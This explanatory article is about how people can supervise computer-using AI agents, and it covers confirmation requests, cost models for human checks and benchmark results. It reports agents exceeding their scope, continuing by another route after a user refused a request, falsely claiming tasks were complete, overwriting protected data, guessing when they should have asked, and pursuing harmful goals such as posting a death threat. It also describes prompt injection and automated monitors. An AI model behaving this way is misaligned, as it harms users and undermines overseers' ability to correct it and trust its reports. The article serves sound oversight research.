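# Computer-using agents and how people can supervise them

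## What a computer-using agent does and where a person can supervise it

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as for two museum tickets on Saturday, and the agent opens a browser, finds the ticket page, fills in the form and pays. A chatbot only produces text, which has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. Coding agents also take actions, but they do so by writing files and running commands rather than through the screen. Much of the evidence about supervising agents comes from coding agents.

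Supervision, which many authors call "oversight", means whatever a person does to direct, check, correct or stop an agent. It matters because these agents take actions, so their mistakes can have effects before anyone notices them. An agent that books the wrong Saturday, for example, has already spent the user's money by the time the user finds out. People therefore need to know how best to supervise such an agent, and whether it helps when the agent can signal accurately how unsure it is.

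### The working loop

The museum tickets example comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to show where a person might want to step in. The example also shows how the agent runs in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action.

Suppose the browser shows the museum's ticket page. Software takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input, next to the user's request and the earlier screenshots and actions. The model then reasons in writing that the calendar is closed and the user wants Saturday, so the next step is to open the calendar. It outputs a click at a certain point on the screen, which a virtual mouse carries out. The calendar opens, the software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats for the date, the number of visitors, the name and email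 address, and the payment. The loop ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs the user. Google's 2025 model for browsers worked in much the same way, but also received the address of the current page when needed, according to BGR's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Is An AI Model*.

The museum doesn't have to do anything to support this design. Its site needs no API (an interface through which programs exchange data directly), because the agent uses the same buttons as everyone else. But the model gets its information about the page mainly from screenshots, which don't show what is below the edge of the window. In one task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the agent to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, although the section's header was visible.

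### From public beta to product

Anthropic released the first computer-using agent from a leading AI company on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to start with low-risk tasks. It was a tool for programmers, who had to supply a computer and send the model screenshots of it, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent that runs on its Computer-Using Agent model, to Pro subscribers in the United States.

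By late 2026, ordinary users and companies can get such agents. In March 2026, Anthropic let Claude operate the Mac desktop as a research preview. The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop* reported that Claude first tries direct connections to services such as Slack or a calendar, and takes over the screen only where none exists. Google later added a similar feature to its Gemini app for Mac, for paying subscribers in the United States. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now take control of your Mac* called Google slightly late because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic already had comparable features.

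Microsoft made computer-using agents generally available in Copilot Studio, its tool for building company agents, on 13 May 2026. Microsoft gives the example of Graebel, a firm that handles employee relocations. Graebel's agent reads incoming emails, checks the requests against business rules, and enters them into an in-house system through its user interface, because the system has no API. These agents are still far from dependable. Microsoft puts their success rate at about 80% on web tasks and 35% on desktop applications.

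### Why acting raises the stakes

The case for treating these agents differently from chatbots rests on five premises, and they are not equally strong.

A computer-using agent's actions take effect before the user reads anything. A false sentence from a chatbot, by contrast, does harm only after somebody believes it, so a careful reader is a safeguard. OpenAI's examples of agent mistakes are a typo in an email, the purchase of a wrong item and the permanent deletion of an important document. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, name agents' ability to change the outside world as one of two features that set them apart from the AI models people worked with before. The other is the length of their tasks, which can run for hours.

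When a task is long, the user sees few of its steps. Anthropic's first business customers were trying tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use a computer-using agent, and most of the employees wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back later, largely because it was slow. Products now encourage this. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* describes an agent that works in a background window while the user's own screen stays free, and Anthropic lets people assign tasks to their computer from a phone. Users can watch a live preview, but the product is designed so that they don't have to.

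An early error can carry into later steps. Each turn of the loop takes the earlier screenshots and actions as input, so if the agent has chosen the wrong Saturday, its later steps build on that choice. Agents do sometimes correct themselves, and OpenAI advertises this ability, but correction depends on a later screen looking wrong. A sold-out notice would prompt a correction, but the checkout page for the wrong day looks exactly like the one for the right day.

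The agent works through the user's accounts, so to the museum, the bank or the recipient of an email, it appears to be the user. Microsoft warns its customers that unintended actions can affect personal, financial and company systems. An agent's scope is what the user has authorised it to do, and an agent can go beyond its scope without anyone intending harm. Mozannar and colleagues mention agents that might send freedom-of-information requests to government agencies, or buy things without approval, during a task that called for neither.

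Finally, content on the screen may mislead the agent. An attacker can place text on a web page that the model takes for an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. OpenAI trained its model to ignore such text, and in an early internal test the model recognised all but one attempt. OpenAI also added a second model that monitors the screen and pauses the agent when it detects suspicious content. A chatbot that reads web pages has the same weakness, but it usually has no access to a credit card. Pages without planted instructions can also mislead the agent. For example, it may mistake a ticket reseller's site for the museum's own.

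These premises support the claim that the same error rate does more harm when the output is an action, and that careful reading at the end doesn't protect the user as it does with a chatbot. How often agents err has to be measured separately. The argument applies less to gathering information, which is what most of the twelve participants expected to use the agent for. An agent used this way is much closer to a chatbot, because the result is an answer that somebody reads.

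### The objection that most actions do no harm

Nearly everything an agent does is arguably trivial. It scrolls, opens menus and types into search boxes, and if it puts the wrong item in a shopping cart, the user can remove it. Software can make more of an agent's actions reversible. TechRadar reported that Google's agent makes temporary copies of every file it touches, so that a bad edit can be undone.

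Much of this is right, and designers of agents build on it. But a backup that restores a file can't take back a message that a colleague has already read. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it with a reasonable amount of money or effort, and the amount needed often depends on when the user notices the mistake. Google's copies disappear once the user is content with the result and starts a new task, or after 24 hours at the latest. A museum may refund a ticket for the wrong day on Thursday, but a refund is less useful to a family already standing at the entrance on Saturday.

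The risk is also hard to judge from the action itself, since "click the button" describes both opening a menu and placing an order. So the objection shows that a person should not have to approve every step, whatever the exact share of irreversible actions. It is still necessary to find the few actions that matter and have a person review them before they happen.

### Where a person can step in

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents announced in 2024 and 2025 and categorized the forms of user control they found or could imagine. A user might stop or pause the agent, take over, demonstrate an action, go back to an earlier step, grant or refuse permission for a high-impact action, or edit the plan. Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that Mozannar and colleagues describe, has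 most of these controls.

In **plan review**, the person reads, edits or rejects the intended steps before work starts. If a request is unclear, Magentic-UI first asks about it. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as small programs instead, which would be more flexible but harder for most people to read. In their example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon is reasonable, but this user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one, and can change the step. The ticket buyer can likewise swap a reseller for the museum's site. Changing the plan at this stage loses no work, but plan review cannot catch problems nobody knows about yet, such as a sold-out Saturday. If Magentic-UI has to change the plan midway, it asks the user for approval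 again.

The user can also limit which websites and applications the agent uses at this stage. Magentic-UI accepts a list of permitted websites and asks before it leaves them. Google lets the user choose which applications the agent may open. Claude requests access before it uses a new application, according to *Anthropic Launches Claude Computer Use For Macs* (Kanchwala, 2026).

**Confirmation requests.** Here the agent pauses and asks the person to approve one action before it takes it. OpenAI trained its model to do this before steps with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Magentic-UI relies partly on fixed rules. Its developers sort each type of action into one of three classes:

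- always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the system asks the user every time;
- never irreversible, such as scrolling: the action goes ahead;
- maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model looks at the particular case and decides whether the user has to approve it.

The language model in the last class is an automated reviewer, a second model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It spares the user many questions about harmless clicks, but it can also allow a click that places an order. Because clicks make up so much of what a computer-using agent does, much of the protection probably depends on that model's decisions.

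An agent that asks for approval too often can cause approval fatigue, in which people confirm out of habit. VentureBeat's coverage of Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model that operates a browser and stops at "critical points" such as payments, raised this concern. Its successor, Fara1.5, pauses more selectively. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* claims that the model still pauses when it should and that the pauses no longer block useful work such as filling in forms, but it gives no figures for this.

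**Taking over.** Magentic-UI includes the agent's browser in its interface, so the user can pause the agent at any moment, click and type in the browser, and then hand control back. This helps when the agent has trouble with a page or reaches a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. It guards against errors only if the user is watching, so OpenAI's Operator required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email.

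**Answering the agent's question.** Sometimes the agent lacks a fact or faces a choice that only the user can make. In Magentic-UI, the lead agent can assign a step to the user, just as it does to the other agents, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues say they settled on this rule by trying the system out, because no data exist on the right moment to interrupt someone.

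People also disagree about when an agent should ask instead of guessing. Cheng and colleagues had 20 employees of a large technology company use a simulated browser agent, which a researcher operated from another keyboard. One participant was content for it to guess when the options hardly differed, but objected when it chose between two quite different products. Another didn't want it to guess at all while they were exploring, because a wrong guess might keep them from learning that the other product existed.

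Copilot Studio supports this kind of supervision when the person is elsewhere. Its human supervision feature sends a designated reviewer an Outlook email with the question, a link to the agent's activity and a deadline. The reviewer types the missing information or answers Yes or No. The run (one attempt at a task from first step to last) stays paused until the reviewer responds. If the deadline passes, the run stops, which is a sensible default because the reviewer has not approved anything.

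The weak point is the earlier decision about whether to send the email at all, which a model makes. Microsoft warns that it may fail to ask when a person would want it to, or ask for no good reason, and that customers should not rely on it as a fail-safe. It also does not enforce a company's own rules, so Microsoft recommends restricted environments, lists of permitted sites, and accounts with as few privileges as possible. Magentic-UI, by contrast, has a fixed class of "always irreversible" actions, for which the request does not depend on a model's judgement, provided the developer has classed the action correctly.

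Copilot Studio's computer-using agents became generally available in May 2026, but human supervision of them was still labelled a preview that month. Magentic-UI's successor, MagenticLite, was released the same month and is built for small models that can run on the user's own machine. Microsoft's *MagenticLite* directs anyone who wants the old version to a separate branch of the code. The new system still shows a record of its actions, lets the user take over, and asks for approval at critical points. Microsoft Research does not list the editable plan among the features it kept, and the new system plans step by step as it works, so a person probably has less to review in advance.

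### Reading the trace, and reading the agent's confidence

A person's last chance to catch an error comes after the agent finishes the work. Agents leave a trace, which is a record of their steps, reasons and screenshots. Magentic-UI lets the user open each step, look at the matching screenshot or ask follow-up questions. How well this review works depends on the checker's detection rate, the share of wrong actions or results that the checker rejects.

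A silent error produces no visible sign of failure. A participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had the agent add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong output or action as right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had approached the task in a "reasonable" way.

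An agent could help a reader with limited time decide where to look by stating how sure it is of each output. These confidence ratings can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If the agent rates a hundred ticket purchases at 90%, about ninety should turn out right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Purchases that went wrong should have lower ratings than those that went well.

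An agent can have either property without the other. An agent that gets 70 out of 100 purchases right and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user decide which purchases to check. Another agent might report 99% confidence in the purchases it got right and 95% in those it got wrong. It is wildly overconfident about its failures, but a user who checked only the purchases marked 95% would find every mistake.

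## When a person's check is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to buy $400 of nonrefundable train tickets. It can buy them right away or ask the user to confirm first. Reading the request and checking the booking takes about a minute, which costs $0.50 if the user values an hour at $30. That is much less than $400, but the agent is usually right, and the user may not notice when it is wrong.

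### A single action

Let p be the chance that the action is right, L the loss if a wrong one goes through, d the person's detection rate and c the cost of a check. Without a check, the user loses (1 − p) × L on average. With a check, the user pays c every time and still loses L whenever the action is wrong and the error slips past, which comes to c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The check lowers the total when

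(1 − p) × d × L > c

Take an agent that is 98% likely to have the booking right. Its unchecked purchases lose $8 each on average. How much of that a check saves depends on the person who makes it:

| Detection rate d | Average loss prevented | Left after paying $0.50 | Check pays if p is below (L = $400) | Check pays if L is above (p = 98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $7.20 | $6.70 | 99.86% | $28 |
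| 0.14 | $1.12 | $0.62 | 99.1% | $179 |
| 0.05 | $0.40 | −$0.10 | 97.5% | $500 |

A user who catches one in twenty wrong bookings spends $0.50 on each check to save $0.40 on average, so the check isn't worth making, even though the purchase is as risky as before. Only experiments on people can show how often users catch errors in practice.

Besides an attentive user, the inequality needs an accurate p. Suppose the agent claims to be 99.9% sure when bookings like this one are right 95% of the time. For an attentive user (d = 0.9), the check appears to be worth $0.36, so the agent skips it, but it is actually worth $18. Underconfidence costs far less. An agent that reports 95% when the truth is 99.9% wastes $0.14 per purchase on a needless check.

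Calibration keeps p on the correct side of the threshold, and discrimination reduces the number of checks needed to catch errors. If an agent that is right 98% of the time could tell that half of its bookings were certain to be right and the other half were 96% likely to be right, the user could check only the second half and catch as many errors as by checking every booking.

So far a rejection has cost nothing, which can't be right. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. Let f be the share of right actions that the person wrongly rejects, F the cost of each such rejection, and r the cost of redoing an action that really was wrong. The check then pays when

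(1 − p) × d × (L − r) > c + p × f × F

At p = 98% there are 49 right bookings for every wrong one, so even a small f matters. Suppose the user rejects 10% of right bookings, losing $10 each time because the fare goes up, and redoing a wrong booking costs $2. Wrong rejections then add $0.98 to the average cost of a check, bringing it to $1.48. Checking saves the attentive user $7.16, which is still more than it costs. It saves the user with d = 0.14 only $1.11, so that user would do better not to check.

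### How long to look, and how to know p

A person who checks for longer also finds more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search for one error in an AI's draft. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each further minute adds less than the one before. In the paper's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time on average only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so a tenfold rise in the error rate justifies about 11.5 more minutes of checking.

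As the AI improves, the work gets faster, but the well-informed worker also checks less, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85% until checking stops altogether. As with the train tickets, underestimating the AI's error rate loses more time than overestimating it. When errors are common enough, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes.

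Lijo tested part of this on a Claude model that reviewed briefs containing nine figures from company filings. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When they gave 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every wrong figure whose source it looked up, so the false rate caused errors by leading it to look up fewer sources. This single-author preprint covers one model that had the costs written into its instructions. It illustrates how a false p affects a checker who follows the arithmetic, but is only weak evidence about people.

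A user can't easily establish p alone. For an attentive user buying the $400 tickets, skipping the check makes sense only if fewer than 0.14% of bookings are wrong. Under the statistical rule Lijo uses, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2,160 consecutive bookings, all checked and all correct. One user won't buy that many train tickets, so p has to come from the developer's tests or the agent's own estimate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI tools in regulated firms, therefore advises buyers to ask vendors whether a tool can detect its own errors, rather than how accurate it is.

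### Horvitz's three choices

This reasoning is much older than computer-using agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier that its developers had first trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

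Each choice has one value, or utility, if the user has the goal and another if not. Write G for the goal, E for the evidence in the message and A for acting. The expected utility of acting is

p(G|E) × u(A, G) + (1 − p(G|E)) × u(A, not G)

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against the probability, each is a straight line, and the best choice is whichever line is highest. Acting is best when the user surely has the goal and worst when the user surely doesn't. Asking is a little worse than acting in the first case and much better in the second, so it usually wins in the middle.

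Some invented numbers show where the thresholds come from. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.9 if they want it and 0.7 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 if they want it and 0.9 if not. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants the appointment is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one.

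The inequality for the train tickets is a version of the upper threshold, the one between asking and acting, that allows for a person who sometimes gives the wrong answer. The probability is also broader. Horvitz was concerned with what the user wanted, but a computer-using agent can also make mistakes in carrying that out, such as clicking on Sunday when it knows the user wants Saturday.

### Many steps

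An agent that is reliable at each step can still fail often over a whole run. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% a step, the chance drops below one half at 69 steps.

Real agents don't follow this multiplication closely. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that worked through APIs rather than the screen. It multiplied their success rates on single subtasks to predict how often they would complete chains of 20. The prediction was 41.4%, but the models completed 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which didn't examine every intermediate subtask. Wan and colleagues suspect the rest is because a model that copes with the early part of an environment tends to cope with the later part too, so failures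 cluster in certain runs. If so, evenly spread checks mostly land on runs that were going well anyway, and a signal that identifies the bad runs would be very useful. An agent's stated confidence in each step can't simply be multiplied either, because the steps depend on one another.

Errors can also cluster within a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Just after visible trouble is therefore a good time for a person to check.

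Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's run becomes safer or riskier as it goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, so that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others, runs on the hard tasks tend to fail first and the runs still going are mostly on easy ones, so the average failure rate falls even if the rate is constant within every task. A falling rate within tasks would be a reason to put more checks near the beginning.

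### Where to put the checks

The most developed attempt to place checks within a run is that of Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?* They began by watching eight people use three existing agents, mostly on screen-based tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, they usually went through the trace from the beginning to the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Zhou and colleagues call this confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and build their model on it. They assume that:

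- each step is clearly right or wrong, with a known chance of being right;
- after a wrong step everything stays wrong until the user intervenes, so the agent never recovers by itself;
- a user who checks always sees whether the work so far is right (in the terms used above, d = 1);
- the user doesn't know the task well, and so searches for the error step by step from the last verified point;
- the only cost is time.

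For each possible next check after the last verified step, the model adds up the expected time. The total includes the check itself, the shortest expected time for the remaining steps if the check finds no error, and the time to find and redo the work for each place where the first error could be, weighted by the probability of an error there. The calculation uses dynamic programming, which here means starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards so that the best continuation from every later point is already known.

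Suppose an eight-step shopping run goes wrong at step 2, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the only check is at the end, the agent spends 140 seconds redoing seven steps. A check after step 3 cuts this to two steps and 40 seconds, but it also adds time to every run without an error. The best number of checks therefore depends heavily on how reliable the steps are. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model puts a check after nearly every step if the steps are at most 70% reliable, and only one at the end if they are 99% reliable. If a few steps in the middle are less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around them.

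To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that worked at a fixed speed and made planted errors modelled on real failures. Each participant did a shopping task, an image-editing task and a cooking game twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. They also did one run without an error. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 16% in the game and 7% in image editing. Almost all of it came from runs with early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. The time fell by about 2% for errors in the middle, and for late errors the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

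The set-up favoured frequent checks. The simulated steps had assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93%, so only about a third of runs would finish without an error. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks, and those checks would save less time. Participants also had nothing else to do, and the agent's own execution took up 78% of the measured time. Most of the employees watched by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other work while the agent ran. For someone doing that, the wait matters little and another interruption is more disruptive.

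The exact positions of the checks may not matter much either. In simulations with the same tasks, checking at random steps worked almost as well as following the model's schedule when the number of checks was about the same. Most of the benefit probably comes from choosing a sensible number of checks, at least when the steps are alike.

The model leaves out the $400. It counts a wrong purchase only as the 20 seconds needed to redo it, which assumes the shop always refunds the money. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. A product probably needs both a schedule of checks that saves time on routine work and a separate rule for actions that nobody can undo.

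### Where the assumptions break down

A person's attention to one request depends on how many came before, which the inequality leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that handle files. Problems with user review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to approve everything, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read such requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is small and the habits are self-reported, but the result fits the suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

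A needless request therefore wastes money as well as time. If questions about trivial clicks lower d from 0.9 to 0.8 by the time the $400 purchase comes up, the user loses another $0.80 on average.

Detection may also fall because the agent improves. Professional inspectors miss rare faults disproportionately often, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this to argue that checking highly accurate AI can become more expensive. Suppose the ticket agent improves from 98% to 99.8%. A check at d = 0.9 still saves $0.72, but if the rarity of errors lowers d to 0.5, it saves $0.40, which no longer covers its cost. The user is still better off than with the old agent, because the average loss without any check is now $0.80.

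Agents seem able to ask fewer questions without performing much worse. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions per task. This cut their measure of the user's effort by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they got with unlimited questions. The measure gives more weight to questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have answered itself. However, the users were simulated, and the limit didn't apply to confirmations that the service's rules required. The result therefore supports dropping avoidable questions, but doesn't show that an agent can safely stop asking before it spends money.

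The cost of a check also varies when several agents share one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model with separate costs for interrupting the person, for answering, and for the delay while a question waits. In this model, an agent that has other work to do may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. An agent that asks something it could have found in old records may also delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. So an agent's own uncertainty isn't enough to decide whether it should ask.

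L is often the hardest number to estimate. The loss from an email to the wrong person depends on who that person is, and perhaps on whether they open it. Confirmation requests can make L even harder to estimate by showing a command instead of its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

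A rough estimate of L is often enough. Lijo calculates how much an error would have to cost to change the decision, without estimating what errors actually cost. For a ticket agent that is right 98% of the time and an attentive user, that amount is $28, so the user only has to judge whether a mistake would cost more. Even if the user checks the action and rejects it, the loss may still occur. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way.

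Finally, some people want to decide for themselves even when the agent would have decided correctly. The inequality doesn't include the value they place on this. Zhou and colleagues' participants preferred more checks, perhaps for this reason, but 71% of them also thought that the checks saved time and 81% that they reduced errors, so they may have just liked the results. The checks they wanted also didn't always match the risk. For example, they expected to need few checks on shopping because it seemed easy, although agents often failed at it.

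LookOut accommodated such preferences by letting users set the thresholds for asking and acting themselves, without working out any utilities. If a computer-using agent has a similar setting, someone who wants to approve every purchase can use it to require that, regardless of the calculated utilities.

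## How agents go wrong when they act for a user

Whether a check is worth doing depends on how often the agent is wrong. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, measure failure rates, but only on tasks that someone chose, often because agents were likely to fail at them. Incident reports show what agents have done to real users, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs that went well.

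### How often agents finish the job

The best agents now usually succeed on short tasks. The original OSWorld benchmark consists of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results for the "Verified" version, listed the top system at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%.

Agents do much worse on work that takes hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the company's rules, find receipts in an email account and the matching charges at a bank, look up the employee's details in an earlier report, and fill in an old web form. Halfway through, a new email can arrive that changes the claim. The best agent in June 2026, Claude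 Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

According to Epoch AI, each task has about 27 checkpoints, and a task counts as complete only if the result passes all of them. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, which was 54.8% for Opus 4.8. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a completion rate of zero. Neither figure measures exactly how often the work is good enough to use, because a failed checkpoint could be something trivial, like a file name, or something important, like the amount of the claim. But full completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a task and not look at it again.

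OpenAI reports 72.6% for its newer model GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks benchmark results, these scores cover only the tasks that run offline. So they don't show that Astra finishes three and a half times as many tasks as Opus 4.8.

Other companies have published newer full-completion figures. Several of them appear on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a company that helped develop the benchmark:

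| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, via Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, via Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |

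Completion rates have clearly risen since June, but it is hard to tell by how much. Snorkel AI lists two scores for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 13 points apart, and doesn't explain the difference. Steel.dev warns that the benchmark's August release changed the tasks and grading, which may explain the gap. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Even in the run with the highest score, more than half of the tasks had something missing or wrong.

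The best setting in June cost about $72 per task, while doing the median task by hand costs about $48 for a user who values an hour at $30.

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Length doesn't fully explain the failures, because only 11.1% of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour were easy for agents, meaning an average partial score above 0.7. On one hotel booking page, a promotional pop-up keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent takes a screenshot, reasons about it, and clicks where the close button used to be. Users can supervise failures like this fairly easily, because the agent is visibly stuck and they can take over for one click.

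### Failures that look like success

Most failures in long tasks are harder to see. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could generally click and write code well enough, but they failed because they lost track of the user's constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, or didn't check their work before submitting it.

In one task, an agent enters approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues send chat messages. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the new purchases. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. Plan review wouldn't have caught either error, because the messages hadn't arrived when the work started and a plan to add the approved purchases is correct.

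The agent's own report isn't much help in spotting failures either. *CURA* (2026) examined a desktop agent that fully solved about four in five of its tasks. In 64 of its 71 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming that the task was complete, and in 61 of those 64 it didn't mention any obstacle. It didn't declare failure in any of the 71.

These numbers give a rough estimate of how often the agent's claim of completion is false. Seventy-one failures at a 20% failure rate imply about 284 successful runs. If all of those also ended with a claim of completion, about 18% of the claims were false. A user who reads "done" therefore has little more reason to think the task succeeded than one who knows only that the agent fails 20% of the time. This estimate covers one agent on one set of tasks, but it shows why users can't rely on the agent to report its failures.

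### Guessing when it should ask

Ordinary users often write tasks less carefully than benchmark designers do. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people bring their own tasks. Two anonymous agents attempted each task on identical virtual computers, and the user judged whether each had done it correctly and which was better. After filtering, the data contained 2,201 comparisons among 12 agents. The platform had 1,058 users, most of them paid participants.

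Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 52.3% and 52.0% of tasks judged correct. OpenAI's Operator reached 37.4%, GPT-5 34.3% and GPT-4.1 only 8.6%. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. The study's findings about instructions will probably stay relevant longer. The users' requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. Agents that worked only through the screen typically guessed instead of asking, and one wrong guess led to further errors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were better at asking.

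In comparisons, users preferred agents that asked one or two questions more often than agents that asked none or many. This is only a correlation, and the two agents that Wang and colleagues praise for asking were also among the four highest ranked, so users may have liked them for other reasons. Still, it fits the result for simulated customer-service agents, which kept most of their task score when limited to between one and three questions.

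Newer agents still sometimes guess instead of asking the user. *OSWorld 2.0* includes a simulated user who can supply missing facts. In one task, the agent fills in an application for a student visa document, but the evidence of the student's finances is missing. Weaker agents submitted the incomplete application instead of asking for the evidence. Only six of the 108 tasks were designed to test whether an agent asks, which is too few to rank the models on this ability. On those six, Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%.

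### Carrying out a request that makes no sense

Sometimes the request itself is the problem. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a real desktop system, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior. In the table, "intended" means the agent's reasoning and actions aimed at the bad outcome, and "carried out" means the agent reached it.

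| Pattern | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the context | Post the text of a file as a comment on someone's page, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
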